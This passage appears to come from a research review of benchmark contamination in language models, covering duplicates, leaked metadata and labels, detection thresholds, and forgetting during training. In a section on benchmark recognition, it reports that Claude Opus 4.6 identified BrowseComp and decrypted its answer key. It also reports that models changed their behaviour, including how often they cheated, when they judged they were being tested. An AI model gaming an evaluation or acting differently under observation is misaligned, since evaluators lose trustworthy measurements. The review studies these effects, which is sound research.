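| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Exact duplicates mostly helped with the tasks they copied, which looks like memorization. Semantic duplicates helped less with those tasks but about equally with the unseen half. Each figure has a standard error of more than three points, so the seven-point gain on the unseen half could be partly chance.

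Accuracy on HumanEval rose by 11.7 points, more than on MBPP itself, which doesn't fit the idea of shallow generalization. A plausible explanation is that the duplicates taught programming well. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several different solutions to each task, with a comment above every line of code, and a program checked that each solution worked. Olmo 3 may have become a better programmer, in which case at least part of its gain on MBPP reflects real improvement.

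### A more realistic dose

In normal training, a model sees duplicates mixed in with much other material. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from the MBPP search that each test item has about four duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They then reproduced this rate for MuSR, using three base models and 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. In one version of the data, they replaced 500 examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of the 125 seen mysteries. In another, they replaced the 500 with exact copies, again four per mystery. The table shows percent accuracy after ten passes through the data.

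| Model | Half of MuSR | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each difference was statistically significant. The Olmo 3 result is the least certain. After five passes, the duplicates had made no difference to its unseen score, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent.

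The two Qwen models answered nearly every seen mystery correctly after training on exact copies, but only about three-quarters after training on semantic duplicates. On the unseen half, no model showed a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of training. Exact wording thus helps a model most with the leaked items, while practice on the same type of puzzle can help with the rest of the benchmark whether or not the wording matches.

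The exact copies and the semantic duplicates both included answers. Under the four-level taxonomy, the exact copies were label-level leaks, but the semantic duplicates were still classed as semantic-level because the definition of that level doesn't depend on labels. The experiment therefore doesn't show how reworded questions would affect a model if their answers were left out.

It is also unclear whether the rate of duplication was realistic. The rate comes from MBPP, whose tasks are short and common, and the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the part of Olmo 3's data that it searched. All 125 seen mysteries had duplicates at once, so duplicates of a single benchmark made up 5 percent of the training examples. The experiment shows what could happen if MuSR were as widely duplicated as MBPP, which may be a fair assumption for a popular benchmark but not for an obscure one.

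### Texts that are only similar

Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts in its training data that were closest to benchmark items by cosine similarity. Accuracy changed little on MuSR, from 66.0 percent to 68.6 or 65.3 percent depending on the source of the texts, and on MBPP, from 46.4 to 48.8 percent. On ZebraLogic it fell from 36.9 to 22.9 percent. They conclude that duplication produces the gains and that a shared topic is not enough to do so.

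If they are right, a similarity threshold alone is a poor test for contamination. The semantic condition in Xu and colleagues' *DCR* would count every text above the threshold as contamination, including many that have no effect on the score. It could also miss texts that raise scores, since a problem with the same solution but a different story may fall below the threshold.

However, the null result is weaker than it first appears. The closest texts to MuSR had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and none contained anything like a MuSR mystery, so they are a poor test of whether similar material helps. Most of the ZebraLogic matches were the same type of puzzle but far easier, and training on them may have taught Olmo 3 habits that fail on hard puzzles. MBPP provides the fairest comparison, but on its unseen half, the scores for similar texts and semantic duplicates differed by only 4.8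 points, about one standard error of the difference.

The gains on unseen items also complicate the conclusion. Training on duplicates of some murder mysteries also helped with others that were exactly the same type but not duplicated in the training text. In a related finding, *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that training data from the same domain as the test often helped GPT-2 Large, an older and much smaller model, as much as the test data did.

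Some non-duplicates probably raise scores, but closeness in an embedding doesn't identify them. A text's effect seems to depend on whether it gives practice in the specific format and reasoning that the benchmark requires. The formal conditions compare a training text with one benchmark item at a time, so they can't capture a gain that spreads from one item to another.

### Similarity thresholds in practice

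Developers still need a rule for deciding which texts to remove. In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) tested several rules on 16 public collections of math problems for reinforcement learning, using six benchmarks, including GSM8K. Two reviewers classified pairs of training and test problems without knowing their similarity scores. The table gives results for collections and benchmark questions that Xin set aside for a final check. Each cosine rule also removed problems with heavy word overlap.

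| Rule for removing a training problem | Flagged pairs that were contaminated | Contaminated pairs that the rule flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| At least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| At least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| At least 0.98 | 70% | 30% |
| Exact match, or the verdict of a language model on close candidates | 98% | 98% |

The percentages in the last column cover only pairs that an initial search had found, so they don't include contamination that the search missed. Even so, no cosine threshold did well on both measures. In a separate sample, a threshold of 0.80 would have removed 59 training problems, and reviewers judged 52 of them to be different problems from the test items.

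This appears to contradict the finding from Olmo 3's data that 60 to 85 percent of matches above 0.8 were duplicates. The two studies used different embedding models and subjects, and they also define duplicates differently. Xin does not count a problem with the same template but different numbers as contamination, so removing it is an error. Spiesberger and colleagues would probably count many such problems as duplicates. The same threshold can therefore look accurate or useless depending on whether a problem with changed numbers counts as a duplicate.

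Di and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with programming tasks. They divide overlap into functionally identical tasks, nearly identical tasks and tasks with shared logic, and count all three as contaminated. On 540 pairs they labeled by hand, the best single similarity threshold scored 0.58 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Their full system, with GPT-5 as judge, scored 0.92. Yang and colleagues designed their method to find rewordings, a narrower kind of overlap. It wrongly flagged none of these pairs but found only 17 percent of the contaminated ones, even with GPT-5 as judge.

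A single similarity threshold can also fail within one benchmark. Yang and colleagues compared questions from different MMLU subjects and found that abstract algebra questions resemble one another far more than sociology questions do. A threshold of 0.8 might work for algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while a threshold of 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

### Machine-generated training data

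Much of the text in current training corpora comes from other language models, which have often been exposed to the benchmarks. A model that has learned a benchmark can reproduce its content in new words without anyone intending it. For example, an OpenAI model generated CodeAlpaca, an early dataset of 20,000 programming instructions. Yang and colleagues found rewordings of 21 HumanEval tasks in it, 12.8 percent of the benchmark. Some of these may be coincidences, since one of the tasks is to add up the numbers from 1 to n.

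The risk depends on what developers ask the generator to write. *From Amateur to Master* (2025) describes a project that generated study material in five subjects, including econometrics and psychology. Only 25 of the 20,685 texts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a benchmark item. Those above 0.9 covered topics that any student of the subject would study, and the developers concluded that there was little or no contamination. Those texts would still count as contamination under a strict reading of the semantic condition with a threshold of 0.9.

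Translation can put benchmark content into training data even if the model doing the translation hasn't memorized the benchmark. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026), developers translated English documents, including mathematics and question-answering material, into 22 Indian languages, producing about 2.8 trillion tokens. If an English document contains a test question, a faithful translation will contain it too, but a search for the English wording won't find the translated version.

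In *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, Mehta (2026) tested how well several methods detect synthetic data that imitates MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. Matching runs of 13 words had an F1 score of 0.93 on exact test questions, 0.40 on paraphrases, 0.17 on new problems about the same topics, and 0.21 on data that imitated the benchmarks' style of reasoning. A system that combined several signals scored higher, from 0.96 on exact copies down to 0.65 on imitated reasoning. Its advantage on same-topic problems is uncertain because the paper gives two scores, 0.49 and 0.55, for the best existing method. The experiments measured only detection, so they cannot show whether training on such imitations raises a model's benchmark score.

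Mehta also reports that accuracy fell when the benchmark questions were paraphrased, by 18 points on MMLU and 8 on the other two benchmarks, and treats this as a sign of contamination. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models carefully checked paraphrases of GSM8K questions and found that average accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points, though some models solved a paraphrase after failing the original. Mehta's 8-point drops are only a little larger, so they could reflect contamination or just that models find some wordings harder than others.

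*K2-Horizon* lists synthetic data built from benchmark problems as one way test items get into a corpus. The team searched all their training data for overlap with 18 benchmarks and removed 197,149 matches, about 172,000 of them near-exact copies. Their method compares runs of eight tokens, and they acknowledge that it will not find paraphrased or translated items.

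## How can facts about a benchmark change a model's score?

The information level (L2) covers what a model has learned about a benchmark other than the test items. The table lists the main kinds of leak and how each could affect an answer.

| What leaks | Example | How it could change an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name and format | LIAR2 has six labels, from "pants on fire" to "true" | The model recognizes the test and recalls other facts about it |
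| Sources and dates | LIAR2's statements date from 2007 to 2023 | The model assumes that "the president" in a statement held office in those years |
| Label frequencies | 70 percent of the labels in a sentiment benchmark are neutral | The model answers "neutral" when it is unsure |
| Published commentary | A forum post reports that the official answer to an item is wrong | The model gives the wrong answer that earns the point |
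| Training split | GSM8K's training problems, with solutions | The model learns the style of the questions and the expected form of the answers |

Commentary also includes annotation guidelines, which tell human labelers how to decide difficult cases. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) point out that guidelines are often on the open web even when the dataset is not, as with ACE05, which requires a paid license. They argue that knowing the guidelines gives a model an advantage. This is probably true, but the advantage may not make the score less accurate, because a model without the guidelines can lose points for not knowing the labelers' conventions even if it understands the text perfectly. An evaluator could remove the advantage by including the guidelines in every prompt.

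### A worked example with label frequencies

In *DCR*, Xu and colleagues illustrate the information level with ArSen, an Arabic sentiment dataset whose labels are 70 percent neutral, 15 percent positive and 15 percent negative. They imagine that a sentence in the training corpus includes the 70 percent figure. A model that recognizes ArSen might then lean toward "neutral". They don't estimate the effect on the score, but a simple calculation shows it could be large.

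Suppose a test has 1,000 texts, with the same class proportions as ArSen. A classifier labels the texts in each class correctly 60 percent of the time and splits its errors evenly between the other two classes.

| True label | Texts | Read as neutral | Read as positive | Read as negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 700 | 420 | 140 | 140 |
| Positive | 150 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Negative | 150 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

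If the classifier answers with its own reading, it gets 420 + 90 + 90 = 600 texts right, or 60 percent. Now suppose it also knows the label frequencies and combines them with its reading by Bayes' rule. When it reads a text as positive, the probability that the text is really neutral is:

P(neutral | read as positive) = (0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.20) = 0.14 / 0.26 ≈ 0.54

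The probability that the text is positive is only 0.09 / 0.26, or about 0.35, so "neutral" is the better answer. The same holds for texts that the classifier reads as negative. It therefore answers "neutral" every time and scores 70 percent, although its answers no longer depend on the text.

| Metric | Without label frequencies | With label frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Average accuracy per class | 60% | 33% |
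| Macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) | 0.32 | 0 |

Only plain accuracy improves. The other three metrics reveal the problem, as would counting how often the model gives each answer. If a benchmark ranked models by macro F1, the same leak would lower the model's score.

The gain also depends on how accurate the classifier is. In this setup, label frequencies help only classifiers that are right less than 70 percent of the time, because a more accurate one scores higher by keeping its own answers. Every classifier between chance and 70 percent would score exactly 70 percent, so the leak would hide the differences between weak models. Real models are more confident in some answers than others, so label frequencies would probably change only their less certain answers. The frequencies would not help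 on a benchmark with equal numbers of each label.

It is also debatable whether the extra ten points are false. If 70 percent of the texts that people want to classify really are neutral, the classifier would be right just as often in practice. But if the proportions come from how the creators collected the data, the gain would disappear on other texts. On a set with equal numbers of each label, this classifier would score 33 percent.

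### What models know about datasets

Models do learn facts of this kind. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 data tables, including a list of Titanic passengers that records who survived. For the six tables that were freely available online before 2021, both models could give the column names, the possible values and something about how common the values were.

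The most informative case is FICO, a credit dataset that people must register to download. Both models could give its column names and values, but neither could reproduce its rows. We would expect this result from exposure at the information level alone, although a model may have trained on rows that it can't reproduce.

In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) examined knowledge of frequencies more closely by hiding some values in each row of a table and asking models to choose the right ones from five options. In one version, they made fake rows by filling each column at random while keeping its values in their original proportions. On the Titanic data, accuracy on the fake rows remained fairly high, so part of the models' advantage came from knowing how common each value was.

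Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the column names and categories with codes, which suggests that the models associated the frequencies with the original names. Some of these associations could come from general knowledge about the Titanic. The researchers also never hid the survival column, which models usually have to predict from this dataset. Silvestri and colleagues say they did not measure how much such knowledge inflates benchmark scores.

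A model can also learn the order of a dataset's items. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a contamination test that relies on this. A model that has never trained on a test set should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one, so a higher probability for the published order is evidence of exposure. Knowing the order wouldn't help a model answer questions one at a time, unless the answers followed a pattern.

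Knowing the answer positions would help a model more. In the raw data for *AmharicStoryQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about stories in Amharic, the correct answer was always option A. The creators shuffled the options before building the benchmark. If they hadn't, a model that knew the pattern could have scored 100 percent without reading a story. It seems to be unknown whether any model has learned the answer positions of a published benchmark.

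### Recognizing the benchmark

Knowing that most ArSen labels are neutral can affect a model's score only if the model connects the text it is classifying with ArSen. *DCR* includes a test question about the sizes of LIAR2's splits, but a model could answer it correctly and still fail to recognize a LIAR2 statement.

Evaluators sometimes reveal the benchmark, or facts about it, in their prompts. Some of Bordt and colleagues' prompts named the Titanic dataset as the source of the data. Their prompts also included 20 examples with labels in the dataset's own proportions, so every model received the approximate label frequencies whether or not it had learned them in training. The *DCR* prompts for LIAR2 don't name it, but they list its six labels, one of which, "pants on fire", is unusual enough to identify the benchmark.

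Xu and colleagues suggest that recognizing similar data may be enough to bias a model's answers. A model exposed to facts about ArSen might also choose "neutral" more often on AROT-COV23, a collection of Arabic tweets about COVID-19. If so, a leak about one benchmark could distort scores on another that had not leaked.

A model can also fail to retain the link between a benchmark's metadata and its items. Fu and colleagues describe detection methods that give a model a dataset's name, split and format, then check whether it produces items from that dataset. These methods miss contamination if the model lacks that link. Leaked metadata would also be less harmful in that case, because the model couldn't use a test item to recall facts about its benchmark.

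Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes the clearest documented case of a model recognizing a benchmark. BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answer key.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that, after hundreds of failed searches, the model considered whether such a specific question might come from a benchmark. It first guessed GAIA, another test for AI agents, but ruled that out after checking 122 GAIA questions. It then went through other known benchmarks until it reached BrowseComp. It tried the same strategy on 16 more tasks but failed to get the answers.

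Claude found these answers during the test, so the four levels don't cover them. But it needed some prior knowledge of benchmarks to suspect that it was taking one. For a correction to the model's system card, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran 11 tasks that a group of cooperating agents had solved in unintended ways. Eight answers were still correct, and the overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

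Recognition was also rare and took a lot of work. The model used about 30 million tokens on one of the two questions. A model that has to label a single sentence without web access has far less opportunity to identify the benchmark. The wrong first guess suggests that a model might also apply facts about the wrong benchmark.

Models more often recognize that they are being tested without identifying the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which Anthropic found signs, in 43 percent of transcripts, that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of how the choices changed. A model also couldn't work out which label is most common just from knowing that it is being tested.

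### Evidence that the facts change answers

Very little direct evidence shows that leaked facts about a benchmark raise scores. Xu and colleagues trained models further on papers that cite a benchmark, and these models scored within four points of models trained on related material that doesn't cite it. Even that difference may not come from facts about the benchmark, because papers also contain other material, including examples of test items.

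The closest causal evidence that facts about a test can change a score comes from telling models about the test in the prompt. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was testing raised its success rate substantially if the description was correct and lowered it substantially if the description was wrong.

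peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a similar effect from a quick experiment on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. One added line told the model that the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The added line hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result for Fable 5.2 doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that mentioning an evaluation has little effect.

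Both experiments test behavior, not knowledge or reasoning, and both put the fact directly in the prompt. If the model had learned the fact in training, it would also have to retain it alongside everything else it learned and recall it at the right moment.

Bordt and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about recognition. They slightly changed the numbers in their tables and reworded the column names, which should hardly affect the difficulty of the predictions. Accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points on datasets the models had at least partly memorized, but did not fall on new ones. The changes may have made the data harder to recognize. But the models could recite parts of the memorized datasets, including some labels, so the lost points may have come from memorized answers rather than from facts about the datasets.

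Researchers could test this directly, with fairly few resources, by training one copy of a model on sentences that give ArSen's true label frequencies and another on sentences that give false ones, then comparing how often each copy answers "neutral". If the copy trained on the higher "neutral" frequency gave that answer more often, the stated frequencies would be the likely cause.

### The status of the training split

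The training split combines several of these leaks. A model trained on it can learn the label frequencies, the format and the labelers' conventions even without a description of them. It also doesn't need to identify the benchmark by name to apply what it learned, since the look of a question may be enough.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) say in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* that learning a benchmark's format and style can raise a model's results without broadening its knowledge. Their method adds examples from a dataset to the prompt and treats a drop in the model's confidence on other items as a sign of exposure. After they fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, the method also gave high contamination scores for MMLU questions the model had not seen. Contamination scores for other question-answering benchmarks rose slightly. The researchers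 attribute this to a shared format and style, but the experiment measured the model's confidence, not its accuracy.

Sainz and colleagues consider comparisons on a benchmark still fair when all the models trained on its training split, as its creators intended. However, the results can't then be called zero-shot or few-shot. For example, OpenAI included parts of the GSM8K and MATH training splits in GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4's GSM8K score can't be compared directly with that of a model that had never trained on such problems.

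*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, takes a stricter view and counts a model as contaminated if it trained on data from the same distribution as the test, even if the developers did so deliberately. It also distinguishes extensive exposure from exposure to a small fraction of the data. Intent doesn't affect whether a comparison is fair, though it matters for whether anyone did something wrong. There is a separate dispute over whether practice on a test's task should count as contamination at all.

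*Made in Hungary* (2026), a critique of claims about Hungarian language models, describes two examples. ChatPULI's developers included 7,344 prompts from the Hungarian benchmark HuLU in their fine-tuning data, and they attribute part of the models' improvement to this. Another team tested its models on forum comments and news articles from the same sources as the models' training data, while competing models may have trained on different material. This team did not report whether it had kept the test documents out of training, so its results are harder to interpret than those of ChatPULI's developers, who disclosed what they did.

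Disclosing a model's training data may not be enough to reveal contamination if a later benchmark reuses that data. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) examines a translated benchmark derived from XNLI, an older test of whether one sentence follows from another. Two models had trained on XNLI's development split, which is meant for tuning models before the final test. On the newer benchmark, they scored 11 to 27 points higher on the development split than on the test split. A third model, XLM-R-large, showed no such gap, so the test split was probably not just harder. Training that was legitimate for XNLI had made part of the newer benchmark unreliable for these two models. To catch such cases, evaluators have to check where a benchmark's items came from as well as whether a model's documentation mentions the benchmark by name.

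## What changes when the answers leak along with the questions?

Suppose a benchmark includes this question: "A gardener plants 12 rows of tulips with 15 bulbs in each row, and then 20 of them die. How many bulbs are still alive?" A training corpus that contains only the question has a data-level leak (L3), and one that also gives the answer, 160, has a label-level leak (L4).

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token, so training on the question followed by "160" makes the model more likely to produce "160" after that question, whether or not it can do the arithmetic. Training on the question alone makes the model better at predicting the question's wording, which the benchmark doesn't score.

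Leaked questions could still help a model indirectly. The model may find familiar text easier to interpret, which might matter for a task like sentiment classification. The surrounding text may hint at the answer, as when a news article presents a LIAR2 statement as fact. The answer may also appear elsewhere in the corpus, such as in a separate file of solutions, and the model might connect it to the question.

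In most experiments, training on benchmark questions with their answers raises scores much more than training on the questions alone. But even leaked answers may have little effect if they appeared only a few times in training or long before it ended.

### How developers define a verbatim match

GPT-3's developers required a shared run of 8 to 13 words, depending on the benchmark, according to Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. GPT-4's developers applied the 50-character rule by removing spaces and punctuation, picking three random strings of that length from each test item, and counting the item as leaked if any of the three appeared in the training data.

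A third method, MinHash, is common for removing near-duplicate documents. It treats each text as a set of short, overlapping runs of words. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. A typical cut-off for near-duplicates is 0.8. Comparing every pair of documents in full would take too long, so MinHash converts each run to a number with a hash function and keeps only the smallest number for each text. The probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the fraction of matches across many hash functions is a good estimate of that similarity.

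The table applies all three methods to the gardener question, using three-word runs for the Jaccard similarity.

| Training text | Answer | Longest shared run | 50-character strings | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 160 | 25 words | Match | 1.00 |
| "each row" changed to "each line" | 160 | 12 words | No match | 0.77 |
| "12 rows" changed to "14 rows" | 190 | 21 words | Match about 94% of the time | 0.77 |

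"Row" is the 13th of the question's 25 words, so every run of 13 words includes it. Changing that word defeats both the 13-word rule and the 50-character rule. Changing the number of rows, which appears near the start, leaves a long stretch intact. Both rules therefore miss a text that changes "row" and has the right answer, but usually catch one that changes the number and has the wrong answer.

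MinHash misses both altered versions at a cut-off of 0.8, but with two-word runs their similarity would be 0.85, so MinHash would catch both. MinHash is also poor at finding a test item inside a longer document. If a 1,000-word web page quoted the gardener question exactly, the Jaccard similarity between the page and the question would be only about 0.02.

The 13-word rule also can't catch items with fewer than 13 words, such as the ten-word LIAR2-style statement about Trump.

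These methods can't distinguish a data-level leak from a label-level one unless the search also covers the answer. For multiple-choice benchmarks, Singh and colleagues added the correct option to the question before searching.

### Comparing leaks with and without answers

In an early controlled comparison, Jiang, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-small from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens (*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, 2024). One version of the corpus had no added test data, another included the test inputs, and a third included the inputs followed by the evaluation prompt and the correct answer. The table shows average scores over three training runs. The first two metrics measure how closely the model's text matches the reference answer, from 0 to 100.

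| Benchmark | Nothing added | Inputs only | Inputs, prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, reading comprehension (F1) | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, summarization (ROUGE-L) | 16.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
| MMLU (percent correct) | 22.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| SST-2 (percent correct) | 48.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |

Leaked inputs helped a little and leaked answers helped more on SQuAD and CNN/Daily Mail, where the model writes its own answer. We can learn very little from the MMLU results because random guessing would score 25 percent.

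SST-2 looks like an exception, because leaking the inputs alone helped more than leaking them with the answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that sentiment classification depends mainly on understanding the text, and that the added prompts and labels may have acted as noise. But about 56 percent of the sentences they used were positive, so a model that always answered "positive" would have beaten all three versions. This exception is therefore weak evidence that leaked inputs matter more in classification.

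The third corpus contained the evaluation prompts as well as the answers, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the test's format rather than from seeing the answers.

Machine translation allows a cleaner comparison, because the source text is the input and the reference translation is the answer. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They first discarded the examples from a 2023 translation benchmark that already overlapped with their corpus, about 10 percent. They then added the rest to the training data as sources only, references only, or pairs in the same format as the test.

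Leaking source texts paired with their reference translations raised scores by up to 9 points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger one on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with the reference translation. Leaking only the sources or only the references had smaller effects, which were inconsistent across languages.

The team also tested the models on the 2024 edition of the benchmark, which had not leaked. Leaked pairs raised scores on the leaked edition by up to 26 points more than on the 2024 edition, so most of that gain was not a real improvement in translation. With one-sided leaks, there was almost no difference between the two editions, so a data-level leak did little to distort translation scores. The references-only condition falls outside the four-level taxonomy, which doesn't cover answers that leak without their questions.

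Kocyigit and colleagues also inserted each source and its reference as two separate texts, so the corpus held both the questions and the answers, but no single text had both. This inflated scores more than inserting references alone, but less than inserting formatted pairs. Under the formal conditions in *DCR*, this is a data-level leak, yet it had part of the effect of a label-level one. The test used one copy of each text and one training run per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

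Leaked answers don't always help. The researchers also leaked pairs from three languages that they had deliberately left out of the training data: Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba. Even with 100 copies, BLEU scores for translation into English stayed below 2. The models probably needed some knowledge of a language before they could use a leaked translation from it.

### Repetition and model size

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured how the effect grows with the number of copies. They combined questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, held some back, and inserted the rest into the training data 4 to 144 times. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla scaling study recommended for the best use of computing power. The table shows percent accuracy.

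| Parameters | Not leaked | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies added 6 points to the smallest model's score and almost 16 to the largest model's. On unleaked questions, the largest model scored ten points higher than the smallest, but at 144 copies all four models scored about 96 percent. A heavy leak can therefore raise scores and also hide real differences between models.

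*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and inserted test items from several benchmarks up to 256 times. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. Accuracy on test items that had not leaked mostly stayed the same or fell, so the models had learned particular answers rather than how to do the task.

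Memorized answers can depend on the test's format. Wei and colleagues inserted some Winogrande items into the training data as multiple-choice questions, then tested the model by having it fill in the blank. The model was less accurate on these items than on unseen ones, and its accuracy fell further as the number of copies rose. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a similar problem in a language model whose developers deliberately trained it on benchmark test sets. When test material made up more than 75 percent of the training mix, a small mismatch in the prompt's format made scores collapse.

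More copies don't always raise scores. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, scores on several benchmarks peaked at around 10 copies and sometimes fell below the uncontaminated baseline at 20. Kocyigit and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall for some language pairs, but the average score kept rising up to 100 copies. The decline may be specific to certain tasks or to small models and corpora.

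A model can also memorize an answer without using it. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) trained BERT on Wikipedia text mixed with labeled test items from a sentiment benchmark. BERT is an older model that learns by filling in hidden words, so they measured memorization by asking it to fill in hidden labels. They measured exploitation by fine-tuning the model on the task and testing it. Both measures compare accuracy on leaked and unleaked items.

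With 60 million tokens of Wikipedia text and 200 copies of the test items, memorization reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 600 million tokens and 100 copies, memorization was still 15 points but exploitation was less than 1. Reciting labels can therefore prove that a model saw them without showing that its benchmark score is inflated.

### How later training changes the effect

Models gradually forget leaked answers as they train on new text. Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions into one part of a small model's training and then continued with clean data. After five times the Chinchilla amount of clean data, the model no longer had an advantage on the leaked questions, even those inserted 144 times. When the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained, so forgetting seems to require new text.

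The same pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, a larger open model. Training on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared.

One cause is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If the learning rate is γ and the weight decay setting is λ, the share of an earlier update that directly remains after T steps is:

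(1 − γλ)^T

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each training step shrinks an earlier update by 0.003 percent, so about 5 percent of it remains after 100,000 steps. Real learning rates change during training, so the full calculation multiplies together the different factors for each step.

Bordt and colleagues used this calculation to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40 percent of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10 percent. The estimates are rough because an early update can affect later ones even after its direct contribution fades. In their experiments, though, forgetting was faster than the formula predicts. By the estimate for Llama 3 405B, a leak during the remaining 90 percent of training might still matter.

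The timing of a leak matters for the same reason. When Wei and colleagues inserted test items only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. Items inserted in the last quarter had a stronger effect than items spread throughout. Two other groups, Kocyigit et al. and Bordt et al., instead found that evenly spread copies had the largest effect. Their result is more worrying for ordinary pre-training, where developers usually shuffle their data.

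Magar and Schwartz had found that models exploited early leaks the most and late leaks hardly at all, the opposite of what forgetting would produce. The learning rate in their experiments fell steadily during training, so late examples changed the model less. When they kept it constant, late leaks had a larger effect. They also trained on far less text, so there was less later training to erase the effect of early leaks.

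The effects of leaks in the final stages of development have little time to fade. For example, the copies of ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data were in its reinforcement learning material, which is used after pre-training.

Further training can restore the effect of a leak on scores even after it seems to have faded. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, gave four small models 25 billion tokens of extra pre-training, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets near the start. By the end, these models scored about the same as versions that had not seen the test sets. The researchers then trained both versions on clean data from the benchmarks' training splits, using either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked answers, or reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for correct ones. After this, the contaminated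 models again scored higher, usually by 2 to 4 points.

Those gaps are small. For two models that score around 50 percent on GSM8K's roughly 1,320 questions, a difference of almost 4 points would be within the usual margin of error if the scores were independent. The gap appeared in nearly every combination of model, benchmark and training method, which is stronger evidence than any one comparison. Still, the researchers did not repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

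After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also had a smaller advantage on two related benchmarks, GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret this as a sign that reinforcement learning turns some leaked material into more general skill. The HumanEval result supports this better than the GSMPlus result, because GSMPlus consists of altered GSM8K questions. A model that remembers the originals might do better on GSMPlus without being better at math in general.

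### When the model has to write out the solution

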